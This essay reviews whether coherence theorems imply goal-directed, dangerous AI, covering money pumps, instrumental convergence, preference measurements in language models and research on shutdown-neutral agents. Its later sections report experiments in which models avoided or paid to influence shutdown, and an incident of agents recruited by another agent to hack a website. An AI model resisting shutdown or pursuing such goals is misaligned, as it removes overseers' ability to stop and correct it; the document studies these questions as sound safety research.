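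Human choices give some indirect evidence about avoidance. Grace points out that people are still incoherent on the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them can't have been very strong. She adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that humans took ages of biological and cultural evolution to learn, which makes it hard to apply this evidence to machines.

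### Does breaking an axiom guarantee a loss?

Bales rejects exploitability because nobody has found a strict money pump for continuity. He imagines an AI system that weights suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so gives it infinite weight when infinitely many do. The system would pay the same fixed sum to remove either a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-trillion chance of this outcome.

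The system's preferences violate continuity, but they don't give anyone an easy way to take its money. If a swindler promised to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the system would consider the chance that the swindler was lying and look for a better use of the £100, which it could probably find.

Defenders of the argument can drop continuity. Mathematicians can model agents that satisfy the other three axioms as expected utility maximizers with several utility functions in order of priority, each used only to break ties in the ones before it. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as people remember that it is one. Either way, the argument's prediction changes little in ordinary cases.

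Losing completeness would do more damage, because an agent with preferential gaps has no single ranking to maximize. Such an agent can avoid the known money pumps by following Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but he doesn't develop the point. Thornley has the better case for now, since he describes a specific policy that prevents the loss.

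### Would advanced AI avoid such losses?

The case that AI systems will avoid open-ended losses starts with how developers build them. Engineers work to make systems more capable, companies keep the best ones and abandon the rest, and AI systems increasingly help improve their successors. If open-ended losses make a system less capable, all of these efforts should reduce them.

Bales doubts that it is strong enough to remove every inconsistency, and he gives a company board as one example. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

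| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director has transitive preferences. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose plan X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. A consultant who controlled the agenda could lead the board back to the plan it started with, charging a fee for each switch. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Democracies can cycle in the same way when one government replaces another. Bales concludes that the losses must be small in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh them.

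Real boards can protect themselves without changing anyone's preferences, for instance by refusing to reopen a decision. This supports Bales's view, because it shows that an institution with cyclic preferences can survive competition. It also supports Yudkowsky's a little, because it suggests that competition eliminates large, obvious losses. An observer who looked only at the board's decisions might never see it pay to end up back where it started.

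More intelligence might even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One possible explanation is that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 groups of three in which a cycle could appear, while an agent that distinguishes 100 has 161,700.

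Bales then weighs the benefits of avoiding exploitation against the drawbacks. The benefits are limited because a money pump needs an operator who knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right things to trade. For example, a system with cyclic preferences among rare minerals can't be money-pumped by someone who has no minerals. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't stop someone from taking advantage of the system by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market.

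This is a good reply to stories about cunning traders but a weaker one to worries about waste. A system can lose time and money by undoing its own work, even without an opponent. Bales grants this, but answers that it gives the system reason to fix only the inconsistencies its circumstances are likely to expose. He also acknowledges that exploitation might be easier between AI systems, since one might access another's source code.

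The first drawback of making a system's preferences coherent is the time it takes. Engineers who spend a month removing cycles from the preferences could have spent it teaching the system about finance, which might save more money.

A system may also have reasons not to build a more consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C, so by its preferences the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

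The remaining problem is computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most utility functions are too hard to maximize consistently. Suppose a system has to decide which of 50 instruments to buy for a laboratory. If the value of each instrument doesn't depend on the others, it can make 50 separate decisions. If any combination might be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, there are 2⁵⁰ possible purchases, or about a million billion, and the system may have to compare them all.

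Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Camara. For certain simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time, but for a large class of others it can't. An agent with one of these harder utility functions can either approximate and accept some inconsistency, or insist on consistency, in which case it may have to give up getting even close to the best result. A consistent agent can therefore do worse than an inconsistent one, and anyone selecting for success would prefer the agent that approximates.

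Bales doesn't think the computational objection is decisive. A system can simplify the problem by describing the world more coarsely, though it then ignores distinctions that may matter. It can also focus its effort on the situations it is most likely to face. Expected utility theory might still be a good model of such a system, just as a frictionless slope is a good model of an icy one.

The avoidance argument still supports the claim that efforts to make AI more capable will probably bring it closer to maximizing expected utility than it would otherwise have been, especially in common situations and where losses are large, but the argument doesn't establish how close.

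### From a utility function to danger

Informativeness fails as it stands, because a utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does will fit any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. The agent maximizes a utility function, but nobody would say it is pursuing a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit it.

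Shah also questions the common claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest. If it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the error and its effect are both small. The claim is more plausible for errors about something broad, such as whether people want their experiences to reflect reality, but only some utility functions could contain errors of that kind.

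To make predictions, then, people have to say which utility functions an AI system is likely to have. Bales suggests getting this information by studying how current systems learn, or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. As he recognizes, the predictions might then depend mostly on this extra information. If engineers already know that a system's goal is to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on how many or where, they can see why it might try to get more computers without a coherence theorem.

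Someone could avoid needing this information by arguing that nearly all goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π would benefit from more computers, and might treat people as a threat.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this idea by drawing an ideally rational agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asking what it would choose. He begins with counterexamples. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, because that would delay the milk. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it takes time and they might fail.

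Gallow finds that agents with random desires are more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a definite outcome and two others are coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. If the utilities of the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, the definite outcome is best about 37% of the time, and each coin toss about 32% of the time. The average of two random utilities tends to be less extreme than a single one, so the definite outcome is more often the best of the three options, and also more often the worst.

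Agents also tend to keep their options open. Suppose one door leads to a choice between two outcomes and another leads only to a third. If the agent's desires are random, there is a two-thirds chance that its favourite outcome is behind the first door. Gallow finds a similar tendency to preserve present desires, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology.

Some mathematical results show that agents with a wide range of utility functions seek power. Gallow notes that some of this work defines power as having more options available, which isn't the same as having control over people. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. But his result applies only if people know almost nothing about what an AI system wants. If its makers train it to seek profit or win wars, its desires aren't random, and the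 danger depends on what they trained it to do.

### If the support is gone

The coherence argument hasn't proven that agents that violate the expected utility axioms can be exploited, and its claim that capable AI systems will avoid exploitation holds only as a tendency. Calling a system an expected utility maximizer helps predict its behavior only when combined with facts that the theorem doesn't supply, and concluding that the system is dangerous requires further facts about its goals. One response is that the verdict on expected utility theory therefore matters a great deal, because many people treated the argument's conclusion as inevitable.

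Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how this belief shaped research. If every sufficiently advanced AI system will maximize expected utility, safety researchers have to find the right utility function or a way to make maximization less dangerous. If that is false, engineers can also consider systems that, like a good tool, are consistent only within a particular task. A translation program might make careful trade-offs between accuracy and style without having preferences about anything else. People who thought every sufficiently intelligent system would have a single consistent set of goals had no reason to explore this possibility.

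On this view, a premature definition did practical harm by making one kind of agent look like the only kind. The response's strength is that it depends only on the case for inevitability failing, not on anyone showing that advanced AI will be safe. Each premise gives a reason to think that case fails.

But a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. Shah denies that intelligence alone implies goals, but agrees that nobody would choose to build an intelligent robot that only twitches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI systems were best thought of as tools. Since then, developers have moved quickly towards systems that act on their own. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), describes AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. The argument's failure leaves other designs possible, but doesn't give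 companies a reason to choose them.

### If pressure is enough

Grace thinks that critics like Shah demand too much of the coherence argument. They show that any behaviour is logically compatible with maximizing expected utility. But predicting behaviour only requires knowing that some behaviours are more likely than others, and pressure towards coherence could make some more likely without ruling any out.

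She also argues that an agent can look consistent from the outside and still be in conflict with itself. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other decide. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

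In another of her examples, an AI assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the original. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these two aims differently at each step, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it simply likes accepting offers. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to correct this.

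Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's goals roughly as they were, with less conflict between them. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world. A company that gets a new chief executive with different plans every week achieves less than one that follows any of those plans consistently. So Grace thinks that pressure towards coherence also pushes agents to pursue their goals more effectively, and therefore pushes at least weakly towards risk.

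How much this matters depends on the strength of the pressure, which Grace says is unknown. According to AI Impacts, before an agent corrects itself, the agent has to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to be worth preventing, treat those losses as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. It may fail at any of these steps, though its makers might then correct it instead.

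The creature with the coloured balls also shows that the pressure needn't lead all the way to expected utility. If the creature buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls for nothing. Settling on a price of twelve would prevent this, but so would Thornley's policy, since the creature would refuse to end up with five fewer blue balls than it could have kept. Once it has stopped losing balls, it has no further reason to settle on a price. Similarly, an agent with Allais's preferences could stop wasting money by keeping to its plans.

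Grace's conclusion about risk survives this objection, because an agent that no longer wastes anything can pursue its goals forcefully even if it has preferential gaps or values certainty. She needs to defend a link between less waste and more effective action, which is much easier than defending the full set of axioms. On her view, the verdict on expected utility theory matters for describing where the pressure leads but does little to reduce the concern about risk.

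Her account requires an AI system to have preferences distinct from its behaviour, and she admits that it isn't obvious what these are. She can stipulate what the assistant wants in the story of the gym, but someone has to find out what a real system wants.

### If training supplies the goals

Other people worried about AI can say their case never depended on the theorem. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists coherence as one of three reasons to expect goal-directed AI. The other two are that goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable, and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it.

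Levine's survey gives a recent version of this view. After stating von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Levine asks why anyone should expect real agents to behave as it describes. Part of the answer is that competition may eliminate agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so makes the objective explicit.

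Suppose a company trains a program to run a warehouse and scores it by the number of orders it ships each day. A program that moves boxes back and forth between shelves ships fewer orders, so training makes this behaviour rarer. We don't have to assume that the program is rational or that a trader is trying to exploit it. The company has also decided which outcomes count, so it can't justify the wasted trips by saying that the program might value them. In this setting, the claim that training produces a program that pursues outcomes effectively is informative and could be false.

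This response also fits how AI has developed. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. In 2019 the limit was tasks that take seconds. A system that kept undoing its own work could hardly finish such long tasks. Levine also describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. People can worry about agents like these whether or not they accept the independence axiom.

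If this is right, the verdict on expected utility theory hardly affects the concern. The training method still uses the formula, but engineers' reasons for using it don't show that every capable agent must have the same structure.

But a system may not adopt its training objective as its own goal. Levine warns that systems often don't, especially when they are used in conditions that differ from their training. The warehouse program might learn to keep the loading bays full even when there are no orders, because full bays usually went with high scores. Or it might learn many separate habits that work well in the warehouse but don't form a general goal. Developers can also score how a system behaves along the way, for example by marking it down for deceiving a customer, in which case it isn't learning from outcomes alone.

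Training therefore gives a better reason than the theorem to expect AI systems that pursue outcomes, but we can't infer from it which outcomes they will pursue or how consistently. Levine writes that a theory that predicted a system's goals from its training would be an important advance. Without one, researchers have to examine the systems themselves.

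## Preferences measured in AI systems and designed into them

If more capable AI systems come closer to maximizing expected utility, the trend should be visible in existing systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for it in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and asked it with the options in both orders.

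### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The models didn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted function on comparisons they hadn't used to fit it, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

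Cycles also became rarer, appearing in under 1% of groups of three outcomes for the largest models, compared with a quarter for a model that answered by tossing a coin. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on four topics, including religions and public policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the remaining choices on average.

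These results support transitivity, which Allais never disputed and which rank-dependent utility also satisfies. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with lotteries is more relevant to independence. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. If $0 and $100 have utilities of −1 and 1, an even chance of each has a utility of 0 under expected utility theory, but −0.5 for someone with r(p) = p². The fitted utilities were closer to the averages in models that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. This was also true when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for events such as "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028".

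This is the best evidence here for the predicted trend, because the fitting procedure doesn't force lotteries to have the right utilities. But the average error over many lotteries can be small even if a model makes Allais's choices in the few cases where they arise.

### What forced choices hide

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they preferred both equally or that it depended. When asked about their preferences, the models gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

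The extra option can also change the conclusion. From forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently valued them equally. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers again ranked countries. The neutral answers may reflect training to sound fair, and the ranking may come from forcing a choice. Researchers would need to see what the model does in a task where lives are at stake to find out which result matters.

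The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders does make the fitted utilities more accurate.

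But the same answers fit a preferential gap. If the $3,000 falls to $2,900, an indifferent model should start to prefer the car, whereas a model with a gap might still answer "A". A seller could then exploit it in the same way as the woman with the egg and the album, by offering the car as option A to a model holding $3,000 and then offering $2,900 as option A in exchange for the car. Averaging the answers over both orders would hide this weakness, because the seller presents each offer in only one order.

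Larger models showed order effects less often, but the effects that remained were systematic. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". A smaller systematic error can be easier to exploit than a larger random one, because an opponent can predict its direction.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, labels and wording of the question, and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across the variations. They didn't vary whether an outcome was described as lives saved or lives lost, so these tests don't check for the framing effect in the disease problem.

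Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments described by their average return and its standard deviation. The models almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another place in the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an investment. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it valued two investments almost equally.

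Prices test consistency more strictly than rankings do. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the finding matters most for AI assistants that buy things on someone's behalf.

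### Allais, Ellsberg and familiar questions

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used its own tests to check whether several families of language models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering. The paper also studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When this model reasoned before answering, it weighted outcomes almost exactly by their probabilities and valued money almost in proportion to the amount. A chooser like this would take B and D in Allais's problem.

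Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to value money in proportion to the amount, so the model may be applying a textbook formula. Buchanan and Foster made twelve models answer with a single token (a word or part of one) and no reasoning, and found that all of them were averse to risk. The two experiments used different tasks, but they suggest that a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it can calculate before answering. That attitude also depends on the prompt. Models that Tak and colleagues told to act mildly afraid never gambled.

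When the probabilities were unknown, however, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known one-half chance to one with unknown odds. Tak and colleagues describe this aversion to ambiguity as nearly complete in their models. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 experiments that found it in slightly more than half of people. The paper's own study found it in only 6.4% of participants when it asked them how strongly they disbelieved each possibility, so the human figure depends heavily on what people are asked.

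The models' choices don't yet prove that they violate Savage's axioms. An expected utility maximizer who gives the unknown bet a one-half chance is indifferent between the two bets, and may always choose the known one. Experimenters could test for a violation by lowering the known chance to 49% and offering bets on both colours, as in Ellsberg's problem with two urns. A model that still preferred the known urn whichever colour it bet on would have Ellsberg's preferences without Allais's, which would be further evidence that the two have different sources.

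An Allais pattern in a model would also need careful interpretation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of methods that includes an application to language models, points out that the pattern can come from incomplete preferences. For example, an agent might assign utility 0 to nothing and 1 to 500 million francs, while its utility for 100 million is unsettled between 0.85 and 0.95. That range includes the critical value of 10/11, so each of Allais's four options is best in its pair for some utilities in the range. The agent could therefore choose A and D without violating independence.

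The classic problems have another drawback as tests of AI. Textbooks and articles have discussed them for decades, so language models were almost certainly trained on both the problems and the recommended answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for example, uses Kahneman and Tversky's question about two hospitals almost word for word. A model may give the correct answer from memory, or make the usual mistake by imitating people.

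*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) studies imitation directly. Before offering models bets on a coin, the researchers told them how people had chosen in an earlier experiment. Some models read that most people had turned down several bets, and others that most had accepted nearly all of them. The reported experiment had either 43 or 10,583 participants. If a model's attitude to losses changes with what it has just read about other people, its apparent bias may reflect what is common among people rather than a preference.

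Results from *OptimismBench* (2026) fit the suspicion that familiarity helps. One test covers the conjunction fallacy, the famous error of judging that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. The other checks whether a forecast moves in the right direction as a relevant factor gets stronger.

| Model | Errors on the famous test | Forecasts that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
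| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

Anthropic's medium and large models, Sonnet and Opus, avoided the famous error but did no better than its small model, Haiku, on the less familiar test. Other differences between the tests could explain this, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Still, consistency on well-known problems may not carry over to new ones.

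### From answers to long tasks

Mazeika and colleagues began to connect models' answers with their behaviour. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the utilities and what the models did.

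There are several reasons to expect such a gap. An agent that spends a day repairing software gets its goal from the user's instructions, and its opinions about parrots and paintings may never come up. It also makes many decisions in sequence, so small inconsistencies add up. If each of 200 decisions has an independent 1% chance of conflicting with the rest of the plan, the chance of avoiding any conflict is about 13%. But an agent can notice and repair a conflict, which a model answering one isolated question cannot do.

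Each question in these surveys starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of the options it has already turned down. Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps depends on that record. A model whose separate answers look exploitable might therefore lose nothing in a real series of trades. Consistent answers to separate questions also don't rule out wasted effort over a long task.

Xu and Rivera (*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, 2024) tried to measure goals from behaviour instead. They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states each, solved half of them for a randomly chosen reward and filled in random actions for the rest. They then trained a program to tell the two groups apart. The best predictor was whether an agent stayed where it was, since agents pursuing a reward tended to keep moving and to reach states with more onward options. This method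 doesn't rely on what an agent says it wants. However, real tasks have too many states to list, and their experiments with a language model only distinguished between two ways of training it.

### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

Some researchers want to build agents that violate the axioms. One motive is the *shutdown problem*, which is to design a useful agent that doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. An agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between a short run and a longer one, but any small improvement to the longer run would make the agent prefer it and give it a reason to resist shutdown.

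Thornley proposes giving agents preferential gaps instead. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length, such as preferring good work to bad, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the work. Thornley argues that this, together with some other conditions, makes an agent *neutral*, meaning that it won't give up anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

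Suppose an agent is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give it a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. It can write a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but this would take time from the summary and lower the scores to 1 and 7. The average score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately, 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, and doesn't write the script because it lowers both.

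In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and his colleagues train such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent faces the same situation many times and cannot tell the attempts apart. With one setting, a length it has already chosen twice earns 0.81 times as much as an unused one for equally good work. Its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random and then do the best work it can. The researchers found that simple agents collecting coins on a grid could learn to do this.

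In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that a language model trained this way was almost perfectly neutral between lengths. They later found that option order had produced part of the result. A model that always answers "A" appears to choose lengths at random if the experimenters shuffle the options. In October they published new results under the same title, using four models that reasoned before answering. These models chose lengths at random even when the order stayed the same.

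The training situations involved no chance, so problems like the legal summary were a new kind of test. The table shows how often models paid to influence their shutdown after ordinary training and after training with the special reward. In the "small gain" problems, paying raised the average score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | All gains, ordinary | All gains, special reward | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, special reward |
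|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The special reward moved every model in the right direction, but all four still paid about two-thirds of the time or more in the main test. Cullen and colleagues give good evidence that the change isn't just added randomness. Randomness alone would push the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below that on the problems with small gains. The models also hadn't just learned to prefer early shutdown, because they almost never paid to bring it forward. The training therefore partly produced the intended gap in these small models, but not yet reliably enough to serve as a safeguard.

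### Strict priority for shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving AI systems preferences that violate the continuity axiom. If obeying a shutdown instruction has a fixed utility of 100, a robot will disobey whenever finishing its task is worth more than that. Under the proposal, the robot would compare options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties.

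This robot would rather obey and leave its task unfinished than accept any chance of disobeying to finish it, just as the person won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar. The priority must also depend on what the person instructing the robot says, because a robot that valued being shut down for its own sake might try to get itself shut down.

In theory, the proposal removes a robot's incentive to trade obedience for results. But almost every action slightly changes the chance that the robot will mishear or miss an instruction. A robot that followed the ranking literally would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce that chance by a trillionth, and would consider its task only when two actions carried exactly the same risk. Continuity is attractive because it avoids this problem. Engineers could ignore risks below some threshold, but they would then have to decide how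 much risk of disobedience is acceptable, which strict priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

Benavoli and colleagues also defend incomplete preferences in people. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that the answers can't be compared. Someone who has to choose between answers she can't compare may choose differently on different days. A system that learns from her choices could model her as irrational, which would give it less reason to defer to her.

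### Whether shutdown needs a special kind of agent

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as these proposals assume, at least where a catastrophe is at stake. Thornley had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because the agent learns from it that people expect something bad to happen if it continues. An agent that cares about what people want may then prefer to stop. Similarly, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

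The reply depends on the agent caring enough about people's wishes, and the proposals are meant as a safeguard in case training fails to make it care enough. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Experiments are consistent with both views. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated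 the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Much of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions, though none of these experiments involved a system with a strong goal of its own.

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents earn less than they could. Suppose a short run can earn 1 coin and a long run 100. A neutral agent that chooses each equally often earns 50.5 coins on average. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thornley argues that the loss will be smaller in practice, since a real agent can rarely be sure when it will be shut down and can work hard whatever the chances of shutdown are. But some loss remains. In the legal example, refusing to write the script, which is what the training is meant to produce,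 lowers the average score by 0.4 points.

### What would count for or against the coherence argument

The coherence argument would lead us to expect fewer cycles in larger models, but imitation could produce the same trend, since larger models may be better at reproducing the consistent views in their training data. To separate these explanations, researchers could train similar agents on long tasks in which inconsistency worsens results for some agents but not for others. If only the first group became more consistent, and stayed so on unfamiliar problems, that would support the argument's account of why coherence emerges.

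The agents would also have to come to satisfy the axioms in dispute. Developers could start with agents that have preferential gaps and can remember what they have turned down, then train them to succeed at harder and harder tasks, including some in which others try to exploit them, without rewarding or penalizing the gaps. If the gaps closed as the agents improved, Thornley's policy would look like a temporary stage on the way to complete preferences. If the agents stopped losing money but kept their gaps, avoiding losses wouldn't require completeness in practice. Developers could run the same experiment on agents that value certainty as Allais did and can commit to a plan.

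Cullen and colleagues' results are not such a test, because the training deliberately rewarded the gaps and the language models made single choices. The results show that developers can partly train an agent away from complete preferences, but not whether the resulting preferences would survive further training for capability. The inconsistency of current models also does not refute a prediction about more capable ones. It would be evidence against the prediction if agents kept getting better at long tasks while violating the axioms as often as before.
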